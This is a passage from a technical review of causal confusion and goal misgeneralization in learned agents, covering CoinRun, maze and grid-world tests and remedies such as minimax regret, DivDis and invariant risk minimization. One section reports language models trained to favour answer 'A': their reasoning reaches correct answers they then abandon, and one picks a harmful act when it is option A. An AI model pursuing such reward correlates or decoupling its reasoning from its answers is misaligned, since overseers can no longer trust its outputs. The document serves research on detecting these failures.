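If the causes are somewhere among the recorded variables, one can search for them. With n variables, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. de Haan and colleagues represent each graph as a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros, and train a single network for all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask sets the corresponding variable to zero. The network also receives the mask as input, so it can distinguish a hidden variable from one whose value is zero. Training draws masks uniformly at random and produces one network that contains a policy for every mask. MountainCar has eight masks when the variables are position, velocity and previous action.

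The training loss can't pick the right mask, since one that lets the correlate through may fit best. There are two ways to choose.

One way to choose among the masks is to ask the expert. The researchers run the mixture of masked policies, collect the states it reaches, and measure how far the individual policies diverge from their average in each state. They then ask the expert what to do in the states with the most disagreement, and score each mask by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers. In the braking example, such a state would have a pedestrian ahead and the light off. Policies that receive the light as input would drive on, while those that receive only the view of the road would brake.

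The other method needs no expert, only the total reward for each trial episode. The researchers run the policy for one mask, record its return, and adjust the probabilities so that masks like the successful ones come up more often. Testing every mask would take too long, so both methods fit a linear score with one weight per variable. Pong has 30 variables, so the score uses 30 weights and a constant to cover more than a billion masks. This assumes that each variable helps or hurts independently of the others, which could mislead the search if two variables are useful only together.

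On MountainCar and Hopper, trial episodes identified the true causes within tens of episodes. GAIL, another imitation method that practises in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. A few expert queries also found the right mask on both tasks. DAgger, the standard remedy, which repeatedly asks the expert to label states that the imitator reaches, needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the Atari games, trial episodes worked but expert queries didn't, and the researchers suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

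Statistics on the demonstrations alone would not have been enough to identify the causes. In MountainCar, the previous action shares 0.654 bits of information with the expert's present action, while the two real causes share 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so the correlate looks more important than one of them. Once the previous state and action are known, all three figures fall below 0.03 bits, and a standard causal discovery algorithm would identify none of the variables as a cause. The previous state and action fully determine the present state, so it adds no further information, which violates the faithfulness assumption these algorithms rely on.

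The search also assumes that the variables are already disentangled, so that each input describes one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after 30 trial episodes, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries. For the Atari games, they first trained a network to compress each screen into a few separate factors, which is itself a hard problem. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the graph search into a robot policy without disentangled variables, but its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers per picture, so visiting every graph is infeasible.

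### Masks without queries or rewards

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that requires a record of the state variables and the ability to start each demonstration in a randomly chosen state. It does not need a reward or an expert who answers questions.

In their version of CartPole, a coloured square in the corner of the picture shows the previous action. Later in an episode, the square's colour correlates with the position of the cart and pole, because past states influenced past actions. At the first step there are no past states, so the colour is unrelated to the randomly chosen starting position. The procedure masks a feature of the picture unless it finds a state variable that is statistically related both to that feature at the first step and to one of the expert's actions soon afterwards.

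Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the procedure almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert, though it may leave some correlates unmasked. The proof assumes that the expert's policy doesn't change over time, that the expert reacts within a known number of steps and uses only features that reflect the underlying state, and that some technical smoothness conditions hold. On CartPole, the masked policy performed almost as well as one trained with the square painted over by hand. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, a gap remained, probably because the features were not fully disentangled.

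Human teachers can also indicate which objects matter. In Dai and colleagues' method, people attach small printed markers to the relevant objects before a demonstration and describe aloud what they are doing. Software finds the objects they mention and blacks out the rest of each image. The robot learns its policy from these masked images, with the marker positions as an extra training signal. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot doesn't need markers or speech after training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses the demonstrator's gaze for a similar purpose.

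Ten people tried the marker method on a task where a robot puts a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech, or eleven without. Dai and colleagues trained one policy on seven minutes of data with markers and speech, and another on seven minutes of data without them. The first succeeded in more than 77% of tests, and the second, which used plain cloning, in about 40%. The tests covered only nine arrangements, repeated over three training runs, and eight of the ten people had used robots before.

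The method depends on teachers knowing and naming everything they respond to. If a teacher reacts to the machine's indicator light without mentioning it, the robot may miss a real cause. On a watch list, the marked objects are candidate causes, and anything that appeared beside them in every demonstration is a candidate correlate.

### Testing a finished policy

These methods all shape a policy during training. Someone who receives a finished policy might instead compare its failures with its successes, but this can lead them to blame the wrong feature.

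*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that has to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with horizontal pulls. The trained policy succeeded in only 44% of tests, often pulling horizontally in front of a white background and making the upper book fall. A method that trained classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. The background couldn't distinguish failures from successes because it was white in every test. Another method, Cupid, traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls with a white background. Rebalancing the demonstrations on that basis raised the success rate to 84%.

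Changing features deliberately avoids this trap. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, do so for agents trained on reward, in four steps:

1. Find the critical states, where the agent's estimate of future reward is at least as high as in any state it could move to next. These are often moments just before a large reward.
2. In each critical state, set one feature at a time to another value. Keep only the resulting states that are rare in the agent's experience, which at their chosen threshold means those it has met at most once.
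3. Run the finished policy from there for a few steps, along with policies trained on different subsets of the features.
4. Report causal confusion if the finished policy does much worse than one of the others.

The comparison in the last step matters because changing a feature may make the task impossible. In that case, the policies for all the subsets fail too, and the procedure raises no alarm.

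One test used a taxi that must take a passenger to a destination. The researchers added a description of the passenger that correlates with the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so that the agent would rely on the description. ReCCoVER examined 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each destination, all when the taxi was about to drop off the passenger. It flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In a traffic task, it flagged an agent that followed the car in front through a red light. After both agents were retrained with the features that ReCCoVER suggested, it flagged neither.

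The traffic task also shows that a single mask for the whole task can be too crude. The agent should ignore the car in front when the light is red, but it needs to watch that car when the light is green.

Gajcin and Dusparic planted both faults, so their tests are weak evidence of how often the procedure would find a fault that arose by itself. They tried four of the 32 possible feature subsets in the taxi task and three of 64 in the traffic task, and they worked out by hand which parts of the state space were affected. The procedure also starts from a list of named features, so it can't test for a correlate missing from the list.

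## Testing agents trained on reward for pursuit of a correlate

To test an agent trained on reward, researchers pick two features it may have confused, such as the coin and the right-hand end of the level, and build levels where the two are in different places. The agent plays these levels without further training, and the researchers count how often it reaches each feature. They then compare the counts with those of an agent that can't respond to the true cause of reward.

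### Wrong goals and lost skills

A low score on such levels doesn't show that the agent pursues the correlate, because it may simply have got stuck or run into a monster. Langosco and colleagues therefore require two things before they call a failure goal misgeneralization. The policy must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour must look directed at some goal. To make the second requirement exact, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of states and actions in an episode:

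$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Each R is a reward function that the policy might be pursuing. Each d is a "device", a rule that turns observations into actions without pursuing a goal. The weights η are the prior probabilities of the reward functions and devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over the trajectories it produces.

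They tested the definition on scripted routes through a 20 × 20 grid. In one set, the goal had moved but the routes still led to its old position. The negative log-probability, which is lower for a better explanation, was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation. In another set, the start had moved and the routes wandered at random unless they happened to cross the familiar path. There, the agent explanation scored 72 and the device explanation 69. The definition therefore classified the first failure as that of an agent and the second, by a small margin, as that of a device.

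The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose. For their games, Langosco and colleagues instead proposed a likely goal for each agent and checked whether its behaviour matched that goal.

For goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, at least after a little tuning. Suppose the coin lies on a ledge too high for the agent to reach, so the agent runs on to the end. Under Langosco and colleagues' wording, this would be goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a lack of skill. A tester can avoid the dispute by using only levels that a coin-seeking agent could solve.

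Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this kind of failure:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions, which break down in any new level.
2. Some other reward function correlates with the intended one in training and comes apart from it in the test. An agent that earned high reward in training can only have been pursuing something that went along with reward there.

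Almost every practical task meets both conditions, but they aren't enough to cause the failure. Whether it occurs depends mostly on what the network and the training algorithm learn easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour correlates that rely on simpler features than the intended goal or that occur more often than the reward.

### The accidental coin

A policy that does not respond to the coin will still often pick it up because the coin lies in its path. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* measured how often this happens with a policy that chooses at random between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right. With coins in random positions, this policy got the coin in 55.50% of levels. An agent trained in the usual way, with the coin always at the end, got it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. Without the random policy for comparison, the trained agent would seem to pursue the coin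 more often than not.

The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance across so many levels. The paper attributes it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which lets it survive long enough to run into more coins. The agent's behaviour supports this explanation; in one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

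A policy that always goes right is therefore an imperfect baseline for a skilled agent. Testing the same trained agent with an invisible coin is better because it leaves the agent's skills unchanged. Shah and colleagues did this when they replicated the CoinRun experiment with ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so any reward they earned came from touching the coin by accident.

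Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin, but their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, even when no training level had a displaced coin. The two experiments used different learning algorithms, and only Shah and colleagues' network had a memory, so the two sets of agents may really have differed in how much they responded to the coin.

The test needs an upper reference score as well as a lower one, because some levels may be impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that some of their test mazes had no solution. They trained agents entirely on mazes where the cause and the correlate were apart, and took those agents' scores as the best one could expect.

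### Places, keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze, where a mouse looks for cheese that is always in the upper right-hand corner during training. When they moved the cheese to a random spot, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large, so an agent can learn to pursue a correlate that doesn't perfectly match the cause of reward.

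In the game with keys and chests, the agents also pursued a correlate of reward by collecting every key first. Half the keys in the test mazes were useless, and the delay reduced the agents' discounted return, which gives later rewards less weight. Some agents spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key symbols in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys the agent holds.

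Sometimes running an agent for longer is enough to reveal that it pursues a correlate of reward. Shah and colleagues trained agents on a grid where an apple gives a reward of +1, contact with a monster gives −1, and a shield destroys the next monster that touches the agent. One group trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were useless. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

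As with the coin, an agent can pick up shields by accident. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on long episodes picked up shields at roughly the same rate as a random agent, so only shields beyond that rate count as evidence of a wrong goal. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. The agent's own success removed the monsters, without anyone changing the environment, so a detector that checks only the first frame would miss the decoupling.

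### Colour, shape and the agent's eyes

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the route to the gem crossed the red line. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of the preference to how the agent receives its pictures. The game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference, along with some others, by redrawing the objects and using a small maze without dead ends. An agent trained in the new maze to reach a yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

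The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the sequence of training levels. To measure how often an agent reached an object by accident, they made one of the two objects invisible. The agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the visible one, so they counted a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

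Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, though others still went for the gem. These preferences arose because the picture is made up of red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel sees a yellow gem but no red line.

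To check this, the researchers offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split about evenly between the two, and their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have responded to shape as well.

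Here, "brightness in the green channel" would have been a better variable for a watch list than "colour". The result also means that we can learn little about the next agent from testing one trained agent. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable. A retrained agent therefore needs a new test, even if only the seed has changed.

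*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a larger version of the test, with a different result for colour and shape. Agents learned to reach an object of one colour and shape in an 8 × 8 maze, and some of the agents then trained on a second object. Each agent then faced all 276 pairs of objects from a set of 24, for 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that never appeared as a goal in training.

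For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score and predicted that, in each pair, the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. This prediction was correct for 89.73% of the pairs they had not used to fit the scores. Training had not required such consistency, since the agents had pursued only one goal at a time.

Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. The preference seems to depend on the objects, the picture format and the seed, so we can't safely assume from these experiments that a new agent will favour either one.

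Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If both goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the feature that was new in the second stage. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring may hardly learn to value rings. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. A list of possible correlates should therefore cover every stage of training, not just the last.

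Brown and Young predict preferences without running the agent by simulating training with a few hidden variables in place of the network's weights. The variables determine the probability that the agent chooses each object. The simulation adjusts them step by step in the direction that raises the probability of reaching the training goal. Its predictions matched the measured preferences well, including those from types of training sequence left out of the fitting. In a small maze, the simulation could help a tester decide which pairs of features to try first.

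### Evidence from value estimates

Running an agent in levels where it may fail can be expensive, so a tester might prefer to inspect the agent's estimate of future reward. Many agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, so the tester might expect to learn the actor's goal from them.

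Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to a correlate of reward, and the wall at the end of the level seemed to be an important part of that correlate.

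They then made the wall permeable. The actor ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the estimated value was highest just before the wall. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value arriving at the wall. Both goals lead to the coin in training, though neither involves the coin itself.

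A detector built on the critic could therefore monitor the wrong correlate. The critic's estimates are a good way to choose which correlates to monitor, but only the actor's behaviour can confirm which ones it pursues.

### Language models that learn to answer "A"

The moved-coin test has an equivalent for language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option questions. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set and could be any of the four in the other. They used reinforcement learning to train ten small open-weight models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the format of the reply. In the first version, the letter A accompanies this reward, but choosing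 the correct answer causes it.

The test used 135 new problems with the options shuffled. A model that always chooses A gets about a quarter of them right by chance, so 25% is the baseline here, equivalent to the invisible-coin condition. Training with the answer always at A reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B from 82% to 31% and raised the share of questions on which it chose A from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn to favor A and remained accurate after the same training.

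In some cases, the models could still do the mathematics, much as the agent could still jump over obstacles on its way to the wrong place. The models' written reasoning reached the correct number, but they then chose A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a simple check for the correct number found this in 19% of answers, while a language model acting as judge found it in 66%. The gap leaves the true rate uncertain, but both figures were far higher than after training on shuffled options.

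The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and formal logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after training on shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also gave the model a choice between a harmful act and honest work, 50 times in each order. It chose the harmful act in 84% of replies when that was option A and in none when it was option B. Swapping the options shows that position determined the model's choice, not whether the act was harmful. The same check would suit many other tests because it changes only the correlate.

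A further 200 training steps with shuffled options restored only some of the models. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. A tester who checked only the mathematics problems could therefore conclude too early that a model had stopped favoring A.

Part of the effect may come from the training schedule, which at first rewarded an answer letter alone and only later required reasoning before it. A shortcut helps a model more when it has to answer immediately. The task also involves a single answer, so the results don't show how often a language model that acts over many steps would pursue a correlate.

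### How much variety is enough

The obvious remedy is to include some training levels where the cause of reward and its correlate do not occur together. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and randomizing more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agents learned to find coins anywhere.

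The 2% from CoinRun may not be enough for other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the correlate can reduce reward. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left-hand corner. Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the second, where the correlate was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. The third, a version of keys and chests, needed about 10%.

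Someone also has to think of the right kind of variety to add, such as moving the coin. The methods below are meant to get more from rare levels or from data without rewards. Another approach lets the agent ask a mentor for help when a level looks unfamiliar, which requires a working novelty score.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels, so a failure in rare levels hardly affects it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train against the worst mixture instead. They use *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy gets there:

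$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here θ is the level, π is the policy, and V is the policy's expected return under the true goal. In the minimax regret objective, an imaginary adversary chooses the mixture of levels with the highest regret for the current policy, and the aim of training is to find a policy whose regret is low even on the mixture chosen against it.

Suppose the coin is displaced in one level in a hundred, and a policy that runs to the end loses 0.5 of the possible return in each such level. The average loss is 0.005, and ordinary training may well leave it uncorrected. The adversary would present only levels with a displaced coin, so the same policy would have a regret of 0.5.

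By the theorem, a policy within ε of the best possible minimax regret is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, for any mixture of levels. The theorem assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could behave optimally in every level and have zero regret against any adversary. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε for the worst mixture, and therefore for every other mixture.

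The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. If the coin is at the end of every available level, the adversary cannot choose one where reaching the coin and reaching the end are different goals. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If it isn't, the adversary makes the agent practise the wrong goal in those levels.

In practice, the adversary has to search for high-regret levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing search methods. Robust prioritized level replay samples levels from the original mixture, estimates the regret of each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. For comparison,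 the researchers also computed the exact value with a program that solves each maze.

With cheese in the corner, both methods produced mice that looked for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training required about 10%. ACCEL with exact values succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The researchers also moved the cheese to 122 different positions in a single maze, and the more advanced methods worked for more of them. A map of results by position is more useful to a tester than an average because it shows where the agent can still be trusted.

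The methods were less reliable without the exact values. In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent that collects too many keys rarely achieves a high return by luck in levels with few chests. Its best result so far is then close to its usual result, so the estimated regret is small even though the true regret is large. The adversary therefore chooses other levels. This is a serious weakness because the estimate fails in exactly those levels where the agent has never discovered the right behaviour.

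The main experiments also used changes that could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even if the original mixture had no distinguishing levels. This method still requires a level editor that can move the cheese away from the corner, but it doesn't require anyone to suspect the corner in particular. Of the remedies tested so far, it comes closest to finding an unknown correlate by itself.

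### Letting a person choose between rival rewards

The agent in *CoinRun* that lets a person choose between two candidate rewards uses an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It works as follows:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and records which situations brought a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with displaced coins, mostly by moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each. It receives no reward there.
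3. ACE compares the new images with the recorded ones and produces two reward functions that both fit the training data, one for the coin and one for the end of the level.
4. A person sees one high-scoring image for each function and picks the correct one, which takes a single bit of information.
5. The agent practises on the new levels for 100,000 steps, with the chosen function as its reward.

A cautious variant maximises the average of the two functions instead of having the person choose between them. The test used the same 50,000 levels and baselines as before.

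| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| Reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The last agent also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall. This is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentage alone, since an agent that had only got better at avoiding monsters would have no reason to turn back.

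The paper calls the result a more than fourfold improvement because 71.70% is 16.20 points above the baseline, while 59.13% is 3.63 points above. That makes the gain look larger than it is. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. It had also practised on levels with displaced coins, which the standard agent hadn't, so some of its gain may come from that practice. A third agent that practised on the same levels with the wrong reward function would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the reward function.

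Others can't easily check how step 3 works, because the paper describes ACE as proprietary and doesn't explain how it derives the two functions. ACE presumably belongs to Aligned AI, the company of Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the five researchers.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does something similar for classification. Its example is a network trained to tell cows from camels on images where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The network could learn to classify the animal or the background. Training several networks and comparing them doesn't solve the problem, because each tends to learn the simplest feature, which may be the same for all of them.

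Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training images. On a separate set of unlabelled images from the new setting, which might include cows in the desert, the heads also have to give predictions that are statistically independent of each other. For heads i and j with predictions ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ, the penalty is their mutual information:

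$$L_{MI} = D\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

D is again the KL divergence, here between how the two predictions occur together and how they would occur together if they were independent. Suppose each head answers "cow" for half of the unlabelled images. The penalty is then ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the two heads always agree or always disagree. This is deliberate, because a head that always gives the opposite answer relies on the same feature as the first. The penalty falls to zero if one head uses the animal, the other uses the background, and the two features are independent in the unlabelled images.

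A head could also avoid the penalty by predicting "cow" every time. A second, optional penalty prevents this by keeping the proportion of each label in a head's predictions close to an expected value, such as that label's proportion in the training set.

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree on them. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets most of them right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels to choose between two heads, but a single label was sometimes enough. In tasks where the correlate matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128. A person can also choose a head without labelling any new images, by looking at heat maps that show which part of a training image each head relies on.

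These results concern still images, and the agent's task is harder. A reward function that is right about a few informative images can still be wrong about others, and an agent that maximises it will look for states to which the function gives high reward. A person can also choose only among the functions they are given. If both functions rewarded reaching the end of the level, one based on the wall and the other on the agent's position, neither would send the agent to the coin.

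Both ACE and DivDis need unlabelled data in which the cause and the correlate have already separated. On ordinary CoinRun levels, a head that follows the coin and a head that follows the end of the level give the same answers, so training on those levels doesn't make the heads diverge. The methods can therefore help interpret a decoupling once some examples of it exist, but they can't prepare a detector for one that is absent from its data.

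## Finding the causes of reward by comparing training environments

Comparing training environments can distinguish a cause of reward from a correlate with much less separation between the two than ACE and DivDis need, because the correlate only has to predict reward more reliably in one source of levels than in another. However, each source needs its own record of rewards.

A cause keeps its relation to the reward as long as the rule that produces the reward stays the same. A correlate's relation to the reward also depends on other mechanisms, such as the one that places the coin, so it can change when they do. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the difference with three equations:

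$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Each 𝒩 stands for random noise with the mean and variance in brackets. X₁ causes the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. A linear predictor fitted to both features gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A predictor fitted to X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. That predictor is much less accurate on these data, but its accuracy doesn't change if someone sets X₂ by hand to an extreme value, such as a million.

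Practitioners usually shuffle data from all sources together before training. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this destroys the information about which relations vary between sources, so anyone who wants to compare environments has to record where each example came from.

### Testing every set of features

The oldest of these methods is invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, designed for data with named features. They assume that some set of features S\* determines the target Y by the same rule in every environment:

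$$Y = g(X_{S^*}, \varepsilon)$$

In every environment, the noise ε must have the same distribution and be independent of the features in S\*. In a linear structural causal model, the parents of Y form such a set if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y. It isn't necessary to know which variables the interventions changed.

The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset S of the features, test whether the distribution of Y given S is the same in all environments.
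2. Keep the subsets that the test doesn't reject.
3. Return the features that belong to every subset kept.

A quick version of the test fits one linear regression to the pooled data and computes the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. It rejects a subset if the mean or variance of the residuals differs between environments by more than chance would explain.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the returned set Ŝ satisfies

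$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The true set S\* is one of the subsets tested, and the test rejects it with probability at most α. If S\* isn't rejected, the intersection of the remaining subsets contains only members of S\*. With α at 0.05, the procedure therefore names a false cause in at most 5% of uses. This holds however many subsets it tests, because it can name a false cause only when it wrongly rejects S\*.

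The guarantee doesn't limit how many real causes the procedure misses. An empty answer always satisfies it, and we should expect an empty answer when there is only one environment. The target's distribution then has no other environment to differ from, even without conditioning on any features. The empty set therefore passes the test, which makes the intersection of all passing sets empty.

Testing every subset also becomes infeasible with many features, as it did with the masks in imitation learning.

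### A noisy coin in two environments

Suppose touching the coin in a simple game doesn't always bring a reward. The agent touches the coin in half of all cases. Let C be +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and let R be +1 if the reward arrives and −1 otherwise. R agrees with C in 75% of cases in both environments. A light E usually comes on when the reward arrives, and it agrees with R in 90% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. The light is an effect of the reward, like the dashboard light in the driving example.

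ICP has four subsets to test. The table shows how often the reward arrives given the features in each.

| Features given | 90% environment | 80% environment | Result with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Accept |
| C = +1 | 75% | 75% | Accept |
| E = +1 | 90% | 80% | Reject |
| C = +1 and E = +1 | 96% | 92% | Reject |

The test accepts both {C} and the empty set. ICP returns their intersection, which is empty, so its answer contains no false causes but is useless.

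The empty set passed because the reward is equally common in both environments. Suppose instead that the agent touches the coin in 50% of cases in the 90% environment and in 80% of cases in the other. The reward then arrives in 50% of cases in the first and 65% in the second, so the empty set fails the test and ICP returns C. ICP can therefore identify a cause only if both the cause and the correlate vary between environments.

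Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, pools the data and minimises the average error. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) works out the resulting predictor for the original numbers, with half the squared error as the loss. When the light is on, it predicts 0.89 if the agent has touched the coin and 0.31 if it hasn't. When the light is off, it predicts −0.31 if the agent has touched the coin and −0.89 if it hasn't. The prediction is positive whenever the light is on and negative whenever it is off, because the light is a better guide to the reward than the coin in both environments.

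Training against the worst environment would not help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, this is equivalent to pooling the environments with different weights. In any mixture of the two, the light agrees with the reward between 80% and 90% of the time, which is still more often than the coin does, at 75%. The minimax regret training described earlier avoided this problem because its adversary could choose levels where the correlate was no longer the better predictor of reward.

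### Learning the features as well

ICP can't be applied directly to pictures, where the recorded features are pixels and no pixel causes the reward. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, learns the features together with the predictor. A network Φ turns each input into a representation, and a predictor w turns the representation into a prediction. With L_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

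$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e L_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictions. The constraint requires the same w to be the best possible predictor in each training environment separately, with Φ fixed.

In the noisy-coin example, a representation that passes on only the light, E, fails the constraint because the best multiple of E is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. A representation that passes on only C satisfies it, since the best multiple is 0.5 in both environments, and so does one that passes on nothing and always predicts 0. Of these two invariant predictors, IRM selects 0.5C because it has the lower training loss. IRM therefore finds the cause where ICP returned nothing, but it has no equivalent of ICP's guarantee against false causes.

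The next table gives each predictor's loss in the training environments and in a new environment where the light matches the reward only 10% of the time.

| Predictor | Light agrees 90% | Light agrees 80% | Light agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| IRM (0.5C) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IRM also tolerates changes in the amount of noise in Y, which ICP doesn't. In the three equations above, this noise grows from one environment to the next. The residuals from the true cause then have different variances, so ICP rejects even that cause. IRM compares only the best predictors, and those based on the true cause stay the same.

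### The gradient penalty and the coloured digits

The constraint is hard to use in training because it contains a separate optimisation for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1. They let Φ make the whole prediction and fix w at the number 1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[\, L_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} L_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

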